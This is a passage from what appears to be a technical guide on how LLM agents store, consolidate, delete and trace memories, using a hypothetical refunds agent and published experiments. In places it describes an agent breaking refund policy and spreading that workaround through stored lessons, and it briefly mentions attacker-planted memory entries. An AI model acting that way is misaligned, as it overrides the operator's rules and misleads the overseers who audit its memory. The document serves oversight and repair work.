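| Llama-4-Scout | Shopping | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Science | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
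| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Shopping | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Science | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Household | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Shopping | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Science | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |

Discarding the lessons scored 59.9% on average, compared with 53.5% for storing only episodes, 49.0% for storing only lessons and 49.3% for storing both. Other methods scored higher in two of the nine comparisons, both with Gemma. Storing both episodes and lessons did better on the science tasks, and Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes comments on its own failures, did better on the household tasks, with 98.0%. Both gaps are small, as is the one-point lead that discarding the lessons had on the shopping tasks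 with Llama.

The table doesn't prove that storing lessons causes the harm, because anti-persistence also has a mechanism for choosing how to use each set of episodes. A better test kept that mechanism and changed only whether the system stored the guidance or discarded it. Discarding it was better in all four combinations of model and task. It raised Llama's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% on the household tasks and from 34.0% to 46.3% on the shopping tasks. Qwen's gains were 3.3 and 6.7 points.

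This is good evidence against storing unfiltered lessons, but it doesn't show that error reproduction was the cause, because a bad lesson also does harm when the agent retrieves it again. To look for reproduction, Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if success was at least five percentage points lower in test episodes that retrieved it than in those that did not. They then recorded which earlier lessons the agent had read during the episodes behind each new lesson. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points for Llama on the household tasks.

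That is an association, and it could have other explanations. Hard tasks lower the success rate of any lesson the agent retrieves for them, so a lesson and its descendants could all be flagged just because they concern hard tasks. The researchers also don't report how many lessons were in each group, so the largest gap might be based on only a few lessons.

Anti-persistence doesn't fully prevent mistakes from carrying over either. If the model writes bad guidance for one refund, the guidance disappears, but the record of that refund stays in memory and can influence the guidance for the next customer.

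### What lessons do well

Correct lessons can be very useful. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder-Next on 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. They gave it correct or deliberately wrong rules that GPT-5.5 had written in advance. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the wrong ones.

The best-known success on the same benchmark is ACE, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Agentic Context Engineering*. ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when it learned with the correct answers, and to 57.2% when it had only the results of running its own code. Filling the prompt with example episodes raised the score to just 46.0%.

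ACE stores its lessons as separate items, each with a count of how often it helped or misled. It adds new items instead of rewriting the whole text, and ordinary code merges them. The researchers chose this design after seeing a model that used an older method cut its notes from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single update. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model had achieved without notes. ACE still needs reliable feedback. When it built lessons while labeling financial documents, without seeing the correct answers, it scored 67.3%, compared with 70.7% for the same model without lessons.

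Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested ACE and two other lesson-writing methods on more recent models, and added a control in which the agent read all the stored episodes with no merging. The control won 25 of 28 comparisons across AppWorld and a set of household tasks, counting ACE with and without correct answers separately. The exceptions included ACE with correct answers on AppWorld with Qwen3.5-27B, which solved 76 of 100 tasks to the control's 73, and ACE without answers with Claude Haiku 4.5, which won by 74 to 66. The control's episodes weren't entirely raw, since a model had summarised each one separately, so the comparison shows the effect of merging episodes rather than of rewriting in general.

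Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, found the opposite on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They gave agents five past attempts at a task, either as a cleaned-up record of the steps or as a skill, a set of instructions that a model had written once from the same attempts. Agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with the skill, 55.9% with the record and 59.1% with neither. The records were full of dead ends, and agents using them ran out of time in 10.6% of cases, compared with 4.4% for skills. Agents with skills misapplied or ignored the instructions in 10.0% of cases.

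The quality of those skills depended heavily on the attempts behind them. Agents given skills written only from failed attempts did worse than agents with no experience in all six combinations of agent and benchmark. In one test with three successes and two failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 74.6% of the time when the model writing the skill was told which attempts had failed, and 40.0% when it wasn't.

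Differences in setup help reconcile these results. Jiang and colleagues had a model write each skill once, from labelled attempts at a single task, so it had nothing to group wrongly and no earlier lessons to distort. The steep declines occurred when a model kept updating a store as mixed tasks arrived, which is closer to a refunds agent's work. Repeated consolidation can still work as intended. In an example from *Use and Disuse* (2026), a lesson about a desk lamp became more general after gaining support from several kinds of object, while details of an ordinary episode about a remote control faded. This is a single illustrative run, so it does not show how often consolidation succeeds.

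### What an overseer can require

The easiest requirement to meet is to keep the original episodes unaltered, even if the agent reads only lessons. Each lesson should also list the episodes it came from. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system in which consolidation changes the agent's notes but not the recorded history, so the agent can check an old belief against what it saw at the time. Anthropic's dreaming process, described earlier, also leaves the original memory intact. If the shop has kept its episodes, it can throw out a bad set of lessons and write new ones. It should also log which lessons the agent was reading during each episode, because an episode in which the agent followed a bad lesson is poor material for a new one.

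An overseer can also require a gate, a set of conditions that must hold before consolidation goes ahead. The experiments suggest waiting for a large batch, keeping different kinds of request apart, and letting the model add or delete lessons but not reword them. The shop can sort requests without a model, because its order records already show the payment method and the number of days since purchase. *RIZZ* (2026) describes a system that keeps separate lessons for each family of tasks. A lesson should apply more widely only if evidence from several families supports it. Under such a rule, a workaround for gift cards would not spread to late returns.

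Lessons have one advantage for oversight because people can read them. Nobody has time to check every episode, but if an agent writes ten new lessons a week, one person could review them in an afternoon, along with the episodes behind each one. Reviewers need to see those episodes because a rule like "when the standard refund is blocked, find an alternative" sounds sensible by itself, even if the agent learned it by doing something it shouldn't have.

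The strictest way to control which lessons an agent writes is to allow none. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues let the agent choose between keeping episodes and writing lessons, it kept mostly episodes and wrote few lessons. It generally did better than when it had to consolidate episodes into lessons. Disabling lessons altogether worked at least as well.

Before accepting lessons, the overseer should therefore ask for an episodes-only control. The shop would run its snapshot probes three times, once with nothing retrieved, once with the episodes, and once with the lessons written from those episodes. The agent should read about the same amount of text in the two runs with memory. The probes must also test the refund policy, because the experiments in this section measured whether agents succeeded, not whether they broke rules. As in its other snapshot tests, the shop should report each kind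 of request separately.

Raw episodes may not work better than lessons. In the household tests described in the first section, the smaller Qwen model did far worse with raw episodes than with no memory. One good result for the lessons isn't enough either, because all four models that managed their own memory improved before they declined. The shop has to repeat the comparison after every consolidation and keep the previous set of lessons in case it needs to restore them.

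## Deciding what to delete without losing ability

After a year of refunds, most of the episodes in the shop's memory store will be nearly identical, and somebody will eventually propose deleting some. Work on case-based reasoning in the 1990s showed why it is risky to choose the episodes that the agent hasn't retrieved for months, even though they are the obvious candidates and a single database query would find them.

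Deleting an episode here means removing it from the store that the agent searches. The shop can keep a copy in an archive, so it can undo a mistaken deletion, but until it does, the agent has to manage without that episode. (The next section covers memories that the shop removes because they are harmful.)

### The utility problem

More stored knowledge can make a system worse. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering to Forget*, describe the utility problem as the point at which searching for relevant knowledge takes more effort than applying it saves. The problem was familiar in programs that learned shortcuts, such as PRODIGY, a planning program from the 1980s. PRODIGY could solve problems by working through the possible steps, and it also learned rules for choosing among them. A rule saved time when it applied, but checking whether it applied also took time. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues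 (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, concluded that the total benefit of applying such knowledge has to exceed the total effort of testing whether it applies.

Minton later turned this condition into a formula, which Smyth and Keane quote:

Utility = (frequency of use × average saving) − matching cost

Suppose a rule applies to 5% of problems and saves two seconds each time, but checking it takes 0.2 seconds on every problem. Its utility is 0.05 × 2 − 0.2 = −0.1 seconds per problem, so the rule slows the program on average, and the program should delete it.

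For a language-model agent, search time is rarely the main problem with a large memory store, because an embedding search over 100,000 episodes is fast. A bigger problem is that the agent may miss the right memory among the others. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports a test in which selection accuracy was 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested smaller libraries and found that most of the drop came between one skill and ten, with little change up to thirty. Agents in that study seldom chose a wrong skill and more often used none at all. The harm therefore doesn't have to increase steadily as a store grows, and its size depends on how well the search works and how similar the entries are.

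### Coverage and reachability

PRODIGY could safely delete whatever didn't save time, because it could still solve every problem from first principles. A pure case-based system has no such fallback, so Smyth and Keane distinguish performance (how quickly the system solves problems) from competence (the range of problems it can solve).

To measure what each case adds to competence, they use two sets. The coverage of a case is the set of problems that it can be used to solve. The reachability of a problem is the set of cases that can be used to solve it. Nobody can list every future problem, so the method treats the stored cases as a sample of them. With C as the case base, Smyth and McKenna (2000), in *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model*, write the estimates as

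Coverage(c) = {c′ ∈ C : c solves c′}

Reachability(c) = {c′ ∈ C : c′ solves c}

where "c solves c′" means that the system can adapt the solution in c to the problem in c′.

Suppose the shop used a pure case-based system with six cases. The retrieval counts are invented.

| Case | Subject | Coverage | Reachability | Category | Retrievals last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Card refund, several items and a discount | A, B, C | A | Pivotal | 40 |
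| B | Card refund, two items | B, C | A, B | Auxiliary | 90 |
| C | Card refund, one item | C | A, B, C | Auxiliary | 150 |
| D | Heater under a safety recall | D | D | Pivotal | 1 |
| E | Kettle bought with a gift card | E, F | E, F | Support | 12 |
| F | Toaster bought with a gift card | E, F | E, F | Support | 9 |

A case is pivotal if only the case itself can solve its problem, meaning Reachability(c) = {c}. A and D are pivotal, so deleting either one always reduces competence.

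A case is auxiliary if one of the other cases that can solve it covers everything it covers and more. In symbols, Coverage(c) ⊂ Coverage(c′) for some c′ in Reachability(c). The coverage of B and C lies inside that of A, so deleting them slows the system somewhat without reducing its ability.

Support cases come in groups with the same coverage. Coverage(E) = Coverage(F), so the shop can delete either gift-card case but not both.

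Smyth and Keane's remaining category, the spanning case, links areas that other cases cover separately. Suppose G covers {G, H}, H covers {H, I} and I covers {I}. H adds no coverage while both G and I are in the store, because Coverage(H) lies inside Coverage(G) ∪ Coverage(I). But deleting I would leave H as the only case that can solve I's problem.

Cases A, D and either E or F are enough to cover all six. Smyth and McKenna find such a set by repeatedly picking the case with the largest coverage and crossing off everything it covers. Picking A crosses off A, B and C, and picking E crosses off E and F, which leaves only D. If the shop instead kept the three most-used cases, A, B and C, its system could no longer handle gift cards or recalls.

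Smyth and McKenna also put a number on each case's contribution. If n cases can solve a problem, each gets 1/n of the credit:

Relative coverage(c) = Σ 1 / |Reachability(c′)|, summed over every c′ in Coverage(c).

A scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. D, E and F each score 1, with E and F each getting two halves. Deleting D is riskier than deleting E despite their equal scores, because the system can do without E as long as it has F, but nothing can replace D. A deletion rule therefore needs the categories as well as the scores.

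### Testing the rules on house prices

Smyth and Keane turned the categories into a rule called footprint deletion. It removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only if nothing else is left. A second version uses Minton's utility to choose among cases in the same category.

Both footprint rules were tested on a system that valued houses. It started with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems, and it learned new ones as it worked. Once it had 75, it had to delete a case before it could store another. Both footprint rules kept competence at 100%, while it fell to 86% with random deletion and 80% with deletion by utility. Under those last two rules, competence began to fall almost as soon as the store reached its limit. The gap between them may be chance in such a small test, but deletion by utility clearly had no advantage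 over random deletion.

A second experiment varied the limit. Full competence required at least 27 cases, made up of 20 pivotal cases and one from each of seven support groups. With a limit just above 25, the footprint rules kept about 90% of the original competence, and the other two rules kept about 60%.

These results assume, as Smyth and Keane openly state, that the stored cases resemble future problems. If they don't, the coverage estimates are unreliable and the rules work less well. For example, if a shop estimated coverage in January, many of the stored cases would be about unwanted Christmas presents. A kind of request that has never come up has no stored case, so it isn't counted in any of the sets, and an agent that can handle every stored case may still fail with some of next year's customers.

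### Keeping cases that save effort

Leake and Wilson (2000), in *Remembering Why to Remember*, objected that a small case base is only a means to an end. Footprint deletion treats two cases as interchangeable if both can solve a problem, even if one of them needs far more adaptation. Leake and Wilson wanted maintenance to take that effort into account, and they scored each case by

RP(c) = Σ [1 − cost(c, c′) / worst cost(c′)], summed over every c′ in Coverage(c).

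Here cost(c, c′) is the effort of adapting c to solve c′, and the worst cost is the most effort that adapting any other case that can solve c′ would take. A case scores well if it saves a large share of the effort on many problems.

Researchers compared two ways of choosing which routes to keep in a route planner with 1,000 stored routes. Selecting by coverage kept 204 routes, with an average adaptation effort of 3.19. Selecting by a new score kept 284, with an average effort of 2.87, so storing 39% more routes reduced the effort by 10%. In another test, 95% of requests concerned one or two of three cities, and the researchers weighted the new score by expected demand. With stores of equal size, the weighted score led to less effort than the coverage score in all but one comparison.

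Leake and Wilson suggest that a system able to solve any problem from scratch could choose what to delete on efficiency alone, but one that can't rebuild a deleted case should give competence considerable weight. The refunds agent is somewhere in between. Its base model can work out an ordinary card refund from the policy text, but its general training wouldn't include the fact that one model of heater started catching fire last week.

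### A proposed coverage measure for agents

The older definition of coverage can't be applied directly to an agent whose base model already solves many tasks. One possible adaptation, offered here as a proposal and not an established method, is to define a memory's coverage of a task as the change in success that it brings. Let s(t | m) be the agent's success rate on task t with memory m in its context, and s(t | ∅) its no-memory baseline. Then

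Δ(m, t) = s(t | m) − s(t | ∅).

"Success" has to mean that the agent finished the task and broke no rule. If the agent handles a recalled heater correctly in 10% of runs without memory and in 90% with case D, Δ is 0.8, and D is pivotal if no other memory has a similar effect. If the agent handles a simple card refund correctly 97% of the time with or without case C, Δ is zero. The lamp episode might lower the rate of correct refusals from 95% to 40%, making Δ −0.55. In the older theory, an extra case might slow the system down but couldn't take away an ability, so coverage could never be negative.

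*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured nearly the same quantity, using web pages that an agent had visited as the memories. A model answered factual questions with and without a given page, with four unrelated pages in its context both times. The page made no difference in 85% of the 1,157 page-question pairs. Pages raised the average score by 0.35 on questions they answered, compared with 0.03 on similar questions they didn't answer. Of 1,889 pages, only 165 contained the answer to any of the 75 questions suitable for this analysis, and 119 of those pages answered only one.

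Scores for individual pairs were unstable. Moving the page to another position in the prompt changed 10% of the labels (helped, hurt or no change). When Yang and colleagues repeated 1,124 identical requests without the page a day later, 82 results changed. They found no effect of memory on two coding benchmarks. They tested recall of facts in a single answer, so it is unknown how well the measure would work for an agent that carries out tasks.

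Measuring Δ also takes many runs of the agent. The older systems could decide whether one case solved another with a quick calculation, such as Smyth and McKenna's similarity threshold. With 1,000 memories, ten neighbouring tasks for each and five runs per pair, the shop would need 50,000 runs. The no-memory baselines would add another 5,000 if the shop drew the neighbouring tasks from the 1,000 stored ones. The total is about six months of the shop's traffic.

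Even then, the results would be rough. At success rates near 50%, with five runs per task using a memory and five without it, the margin of error would be about 60 percentage points for the memory's effect on one task and about 20 points for its average effect over ten tasks. If none of the 1,000 memories had any effect, about 50 would still appear to help or harm at the usual 5% significance level.

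### Why the usage log isn't enough

The shop already has a record of which memories the agent retrieved and whether it succeeded. Behnam (2026) proved in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that if the agent always retrieves the same number of memories, this record isn't enough to estimate their value without extra runs.

The simplest version of the argument treats the expected success rate as a baseline plus the sum of the retrieved memories' values. If the agent always retrieves three memories, raising every memory's value by 0.1 and lowering the baseline by 0.3 leaves the prediction for every episode unchanged. The log therefore provides no way to tell a good base model with useless memories from a weaker one with helpful memories, however many episodes it contains. Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 memory benchmarks, and none of them determined the value of any individual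 memory.

The remedy is to vary how many memories the agent retrieves and to include some relevant ones that it has rarely used. On one set of questions, this made it possible to determine the value of 79.7% of memories from the log, up from 0.1%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on those questions but rose by 2.7 points on a set of long conversations. The shop could do this only on its probes, not with customers. Runs with no memories retrieved would also help, because they measure the baseline directly.

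### Where the analogy fails

In the older theory, a case either solves a problem or doesn't. But an agent may succeed in six runs out of ten, so someone has to choose a threshold that separates pivotal memories from auxiliary ones. The categories also hold only for one base model, because a newer model may no longer need a memory that was pivotal for its predecessor.

An agent that reads several memories at once may need two of them together, and testing each one alone would miss that. Removing memories one at a time can also miss the effect of redundant ones. *MeClear* (2026) shows that if two harmful memories have the same effect, removing either one changes nothing, so each looks harmless. The same can happen with useful memories. With both gift-card episodes in the store, removing either E or F alone does no damage, so a shop that tested them separately could conclude that both were worthless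 and delete them together. Measuring Δ against an empty context avoids this mistake but makes both look essential. The safe procedure is to delete one and then measure again, or to test the whole proposed batch at once.

Deleting an episode also changes what else the agent reads, because the search replaces it with the next most similar one. If the shop deletes an episode in which the agent properly refused a late refund, the lamp episode may move into the top three. The effect of a deletion therefore depends on what replaces the memory. Δ doesn't measure this, because it compares having the memory with having nothing in its place.

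For routine clear-outs, the shop doesn't need to know the value of every memory. It can use its order records to group near-identical refunds, keep a few hundred from each large group, and run the same probes on snapshots from before and after the deletion. As calculated earlier, about 765 probes per snapshot would usually be enough to detect a rise in violations from 1% to 3%, so the check would take around 1,500 runs instead of 55,000.

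### Rare warnings

Those probes would probably miss the heater. If one request in 9,000 concerns a recalled product, a random set of 765 probes has about an 8% chance of including such a request. The shop could delete case D, see no change in the probe results and approve the clear-out. Months later, the agent might tell a customer that the heater is outside the refund period, so the customer keeps using it.

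A rarely retrieved warning can therefore be important for safety even if it has almost no effect on the average success rate. Minton's formula could account for this if "average saving" included the harm avoided. Suppose the warning is used once a year and has an 80% chance of preventing an injury that would cost $50,000. It is worth $40,000 a year, while an example that saves two cents on each of 50,000 refunds a year is worth $1,000. But the agent's own history can't provide such figures for events that have happened once or never, so a person has to decide in advance which warnings to protect from deletion.

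Automatic compression can easily lose facts that a user mentions in passing. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, wrote 100 conversations containing such facts, such as a drug allergy. They then compressed the model's working record of each conversation to 20% of its size before asking about the facts. The model recalled them 97% of the time with the full record, but only 0–1% of the time with the compressed one, whichever compression method they used. With the best method, it recalled 43% when the record was compressed to 40% of its original size, and 80% when it was compressed to 60%.

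When the compression methods could see the question in advance, two of them recalled more than 80% of the facts even at the smallest budget. The loss came from having to choose what to keep before knowing what the user would ask. Zhu and colleagues studied the model's internal cache, so their percentages don't apply to stored episodes, but a shop that deletes episodes has to make the same kind of choice. Their assistant nearly always responded to a missing fact by asking the user for it, but a customer with a recalled heater may not know there is anything to mention.

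Warnings need a label that the deletion program can recognise if they are to be protected. According to *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), programs that shorten an agent's instructions without such labels cut safety rules at the same rate as the surrounding text. The paper's method labels the rules when it indexes them, checks after each round that they are still there, and raises an alarm if the protected items no longer fit. *Governance Decay* (2026) also recommends pinning safety constraints so that compression can't remove them.

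The shop could keep a similar list of pinned episodes that no automatic rule may delete. Each episode should have a named owner and its own probe, which the shop runs with and without the warning. The list should stay short and specific, because stored refusals can make an agent refuse harmless requests too.

Keeping a warning in the store doesn't ensure that the agent reads it. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the best search method placed only 40% of the pages that contained the answer among its top ten results. For the heater, ordinary code could match the product number against a list of recalls and put the warning into the agent's context every time. The shop would then no longer depend on the agent's memory for that warning, which is probably the best outcome for any warning that can be written as a rule.

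### Deletion rules tested on current agents

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, compared several deletion rules for small agents that run on local devices. Their own rule, CURATOR, scores each memory m by

ρ(m) = (V(m) − λH(m)) / b(m),

where V is its estimated value, H its estimated harm, b its size in bytes and λ the weight given to harm. The device keeps the memories with the highest scores until its storage is full. The table shows average accuracy over 15 runs with Qwen2.5-3B. The last column covers tasks on which outdated or overly specific memories could mislead the agent.

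| Rule | Memory size | All tasks | Tasks open to misleading memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, search favours new entries | 287 KB | 52.8% | 29.4% |
| Delete the least recently used | 107 KB | 55.4% | 33.7% |
| Keep the most recent | 107 KB | 55.6% | 32.9% |
| CURATOR | 107 KB | 60.5% | 42.0% |
| Keep everything, search exhaustively | 287 KB | 62.1% | 46.8% |

CURATOR did better than the rules based on age or use, although its lead over another value-based method, which scored 58.6% on all tasks, was within the noise. The last row complicates the paper's claim that forgetting improves the agent. Keeping everything gave the best accuracy when the search was thorough, so some of what deletion repaired was poor retrieval. A shop with plenty of storage should try improving its search before it deletes anything. (In tests where an attacker had planted entries, the exhaustive search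 also retrieved all of them.)

CURATOR's formula would also undervalue the heater warning. V is proportional to the chance that the agent will retrieve the memory, given its recent requests, and H rises when a memory is very specific and far from the agent's usual tasks. A warning about one product that customers hardly ever mention would have a low V and a high H. To keep it, the shop would have to pin it before applying the score.

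Other systems use related measures. *COUNTERMEM* found that when storage was limited, keeping memories by their measured usefulness scored 5.5 points higher than keeping them by similarity. Xiong and colleagues define one rule that deletes memories the agent seldom retrieves and another that deletes memories that have worked badly, but only after a minimum number of retrievals. The minimum in the second rule would protect a rarely used warning. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes D2Skill, a system that prunes skills by the difference in performance between paired runs, which is close to measuring Δ. None of these rules checks whether a memory is the only one of its kind. *SkillBrew* (2026) calls balancing the usefulness of single skills against the coverage of the whole collection largely an open problem.

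If the shop isn't sure whether the agent needs a memory, the evidence favours keeping it. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) gave models sets of facts about a user, some of them out of date, and removed those that a set of labels marked as outdated. Compared with showing the model everything, this raised accuracy by 19 to 23 points with perfect labels and lowered it by about 18 points with the least reliable labels tested. Vinayaka also tested each kind of labelling error separately with Claude Haiku 4.5. At an error rate of 40%, filtering still raised accuracy by 10.7 points if the errors left outdated facts in, but lowered it by 3.3 points if they removed current ones.

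The shop can limit the harm from such errors by retiring memories before it deletes them. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, describes a system called Zep that marks an outdated entry as invalid instead of deleting it. In *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion*, Schack (2023) tested deleting parts of cases instead of whole ones in case-based systems. The refunds agent could similarly drop long tool logs from its searchable episodes and keep the request, the decision and the outcome. Retired episodes should stay recoverable for at least a year, since a shop that retires its episodes about Christmas returns in June won't find out until January whether the agent still needed them.

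## Tracing a harmful memory and repairing what came from it

At the end of the quarter, the shop's finance department discovers that the agent refunded a lamp on day 34. If one request in 50 concerns a late parcel, the agent has handled about 540 of them in the 90 days since, and it may have copied the lamp refund in any of them. Deleting the lamp episode now would leave the later refunds in the memory store, where the agent would keep retrieving them.

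Leake and Whitehead (2007) examined this problem in *Case Provenance*, which looks at case-based systems. These systems did not record a case's provenance, meaning which earlier cases it came from. Leake and Whitehead suggest that early researchers saw no need for this record because they assumed a system would get immediate feedback on whether each solution worked. On that assumption, every stored case would be correct and nobody would have to trace an error.

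### Verdicts that come late or never

Users may never report back. One help desk's annual report gave a response rate of under 8%. Other feedback comes too late, such as when a product's faults take months or years to appear and its engineers have to design new products in the meantime.

Feedback can also miss part of what matters. Leake and Whitehead describe CHEF, a cooking planner that learned to cook two ingredients separately because they interacted badly. If CHEF later adapts the recipe to ingredients without that problem, it will still cook them separately. The dish will turn out fine, so no feedback will reveal the unnecessary step.

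Without feedback, the order in which cases arrive can determine what a system learns. Suppose a lender's system copies the decision from the most similar past application. It starts with two applications for $20,000, a refusal for someone earning $40,000 and an approval for someone earning $125,000. Three more people, earning $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000, then ask for the same amount.

If they apply in that order, the system refuses the first because $60,000 is closer to $40,000 than to $125,000. That refusal is then the closest case for the second applicant, and the second refusal is the closest for the third, so nobody gets a loan. If they apply in the reverse order, the person earning $100,000 is closest to the approval and gets the loan, and so does the person earning $80,000. (The last applicant is then exactly as far from a refusal as from an approval.)

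A reviewer who saw only the list of decisions would find a clear boundary in both cases. The provenance would show that the refusal at $100,000 was based on two earlier refusals that nobody checked.

### What provenance was worth in tests

Leake and Whitehead ran five experiments on two datasets, one for predicting house prices around Boston and one for predicting the age of abalone, a shellfish. Each system started with 100 correct cases. To solve a new problem, it took the most similar case and scaled that case's answer by size, so a larger house got a higher price. It then stored the new answer as a "child" of the case it came from, with a link between the two. A case's descendants are its children, their children and so on.

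The first experiment delayed the correct answers by 1 to 50 problems. Error rose until the first correction arrived and then gradually fell, so a longer delay let more error build up.

In the second, the system solved 1,000 problems with no corrections. The stored cases had a higher average error when they were, on average, more adaptations away from a correct answer. Both averages could rise just because the run went on, so this is weak evidence that long chains of adaptations cause errors.

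The third experiment compared ways of passing on a correction. After each of 200 problems, the researchers corrected one case at random, then repaired its children, all its descendants, its parent, all its ancestors, any similar cases, or nothing else. Every kind of repair reduced the error. Repairing children or all descendants worked best, and the best methods cut the error by 12% to 17% compared with correcting only the one case. Repairing parents helped less, probably because each case has only one parent but may have many children. Repairing similar cases did about as well as repairing children on the abalone data, but only about as well as repairing parents on the house price data.

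The fourth experiment measured computing time. Following the recorded links took less than two seconds per 1,000 problems on a computer of the time. Finding similar cases took substantially longer because the program compared the corrected case with every other one. But this search does not require provenance records, so it is the natural fallback for a team that never kept them.

The last experiment tested which cases an expert should check first. Choosing the case separated from a correct answer by the most adaptations reduced the error by 75% on the abalone data and 82% on the house prices, compared with choosing at random. In these systems, picking the right case to check helped much more than passing the correction on.

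The gains may be smaller for a language-model agent. Leake and Whitehead point out that provenance helps most when each adaptation adds a lot of error. A good base model that rereads the refund policy every time may add little. In their study, corrections were also always right, and each case had a single parent, while the refunds agent might read three episodes at once. The shop could still number every checked episode 0 and give every other episode one more than the highest number among the episodes the agent read for it. Reviewers would then start with the highest numbers. This proposal is untested, but it takes very little effort once the links exist.

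### Blaming episodes for the errors they cause

Once the finance department has a list of improper refunds, somebody has to work out which episodes led to them. Looking for episodes that differ from similar ones can flag good episodes and miss harmful ones. Repeated Edited Nearest Neighbour, a classic method, deletes a case if the most similar cases point to a different answer. It could delete the shop's only episode about a recalled heater, which the agent rightly refunded after day 30, because the similar episodes are all refusals. It could also keep the lamp episode, because ten other late refunds now match it.

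Pasquier, Delany and Cunningham (2005), in *Blame-Based Noise Reduction*, evaluated a method that removes cases for causing errors, even if they look normal. It works as follows:

1. Solve every stored problem from its nearest neighbours, leaving out the case itself, and compare the result with the recorded answer.
2. If the result is wrong, blame each neighbour that supported the wrong answer.
3. Take out the case with the most blame, and check the problems it had helped to solve correctly.
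4. If the other cases still solve all of them, leave it out. Otherwise, put it back and move on to the next case.

Suppose eight improper refunds are attributed to the lamp episode. If the agent still handles ordinary requests correctly without it, the episode stays out of memory. If two mistakes are attributed to the shop's gift-card episode, the fourth step would put it back because nothing else covers gift cards.

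The method came from a spam filter that classified emails by comparing them with stored examples, some of which were damaging its accuracy. The designers tested it on four collections of 1,000 emails, half of them spam. They also added a step for deleting redundant emails. This step was more cautious than existing methods and gave significantly better results on new emails. On a wide range of other data, Pasquier and colleagues found that removing cases by blame generally beat the classic method. But when they added artificial errors to the data, both methods were far from perfect at removing them.

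The first step treats the recorded answers as correct, which is a problem if the memory store lists improper refunds as successes. The memory of a proper refusal could then be blamed for correct decisions that were counted as errors. The shop should therefore use the finance department's list to assign blame, not its own stored verdicts.

### Keeping a record for each case

Counting errors can make frequently read episodes look more harmful than they are. If the agent reads an ordinary card refund 150 times a month, that episode will be present at many mistakes it didn't cause. The IB3 algorithm in Aha, Kibler and Albert's *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (1991) avoids this by counting both the correct and incorrect predictions of each stored case and using only cases with a good record of accuracy.

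IB3 judges a case by comparing its accuracy with how common its answer is. If 80% of requests deserve a refund, a case that always points to "refund" would be right 80% of the time by chance, so it has to do better than 80%. IB3 puts a confidence interval around each figure. It accepts the case if the accuracy interval lies entirely above the frequency interval, drops it if the accuracy interval lies entirely below, and waits for more evidence if the two overlap.

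IB3 uses 90% intervals to decide whether to accept a case and narrower 75% intervals to decide whether to drop one, so it drops cases much more readily than it accepts them. Suppose that 240 of the last 300 requests deserved a refund. Under a standard formula for these intervals, a new case that points to "refund" would need 14 correct predictions in a row before IB3 accepted it. If its first prediction was wrong, its accuracy interval would run from 0% to 57%, below the interval of 77% to 82% for refunds in general, and IB3 would drop it immediately.

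Aha and colleagues compared IB3 with a system that kept every case and one that stored a case only if its existing cases had got it wrong. The table shows each system's accuracy on new problems.

| Data | Keep everything | Store only mistakes | IB3 | Share of cases IB3 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of US representatives | 91.8% | 90.9% | 91.6% | 7.4% |
| Tumour diagnosis | 34.7% | 32.9% | 38.6% | 16.4% |
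| Faulty digital displays | 70.5% | 62.4% | 71.7% | 28.7% |
| Noisy waveforms | 75.2% | 69.6% | 73.8% | 14.6% |
| Heart disease, Cleveland | 75.7% | 71.4% | 78.0% | 7.7% |
| Heart disease, Hungary | 58.7% | 55.9% | 80.5% | 7.5% |

IB3 matched or beat the full store on most of the datasets while keeping only a small part of it. Storing only the cases that the system misclassified lowered accuracy on every dataset, because the system nearly always misclassifies a faulty case and therefore stores it. In an artificial test with 10% noise, faulty cases made up 28% of that system's store. An agent that stores only its surprising episodes could have the same problem.

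Aha and colleagues acknowledge that IB3 can't distinguish a faulty case from a correct one about something rare. The heater episode could disappear after a single bad match. For the shop, a poor record therefore justifies investigating an episode but not deleting it automatically.

IB3 also scores cases it hasn't accepted yet by checking what they would have predicted, without using them to make decisions. This may be more useful to the shop, which could replay past requests with a new episode in the agent's context and check the decisions before the episode affects any customer.

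### From a log to a cause

To have records like these, the shop needs to log customer requests the way testers log probes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that a retrieval log shows which entries matched, while the assembled prompt shows whether the model received them as evidence, as a preference or as an instruction. The shop should store the exact text of each prompt, the version of every episode and lesson in it, the model version, the tool calls, and the identifier of the new episode. The program that runs the agent has to write this log, because the model's account of what influenced it may be wrong.

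Without a log of the entries an agent retrieved, operators may retrain or replace the base model when the fault is in the agent's memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites an experiment in which corrupted shared memory looked like a misaligned model.

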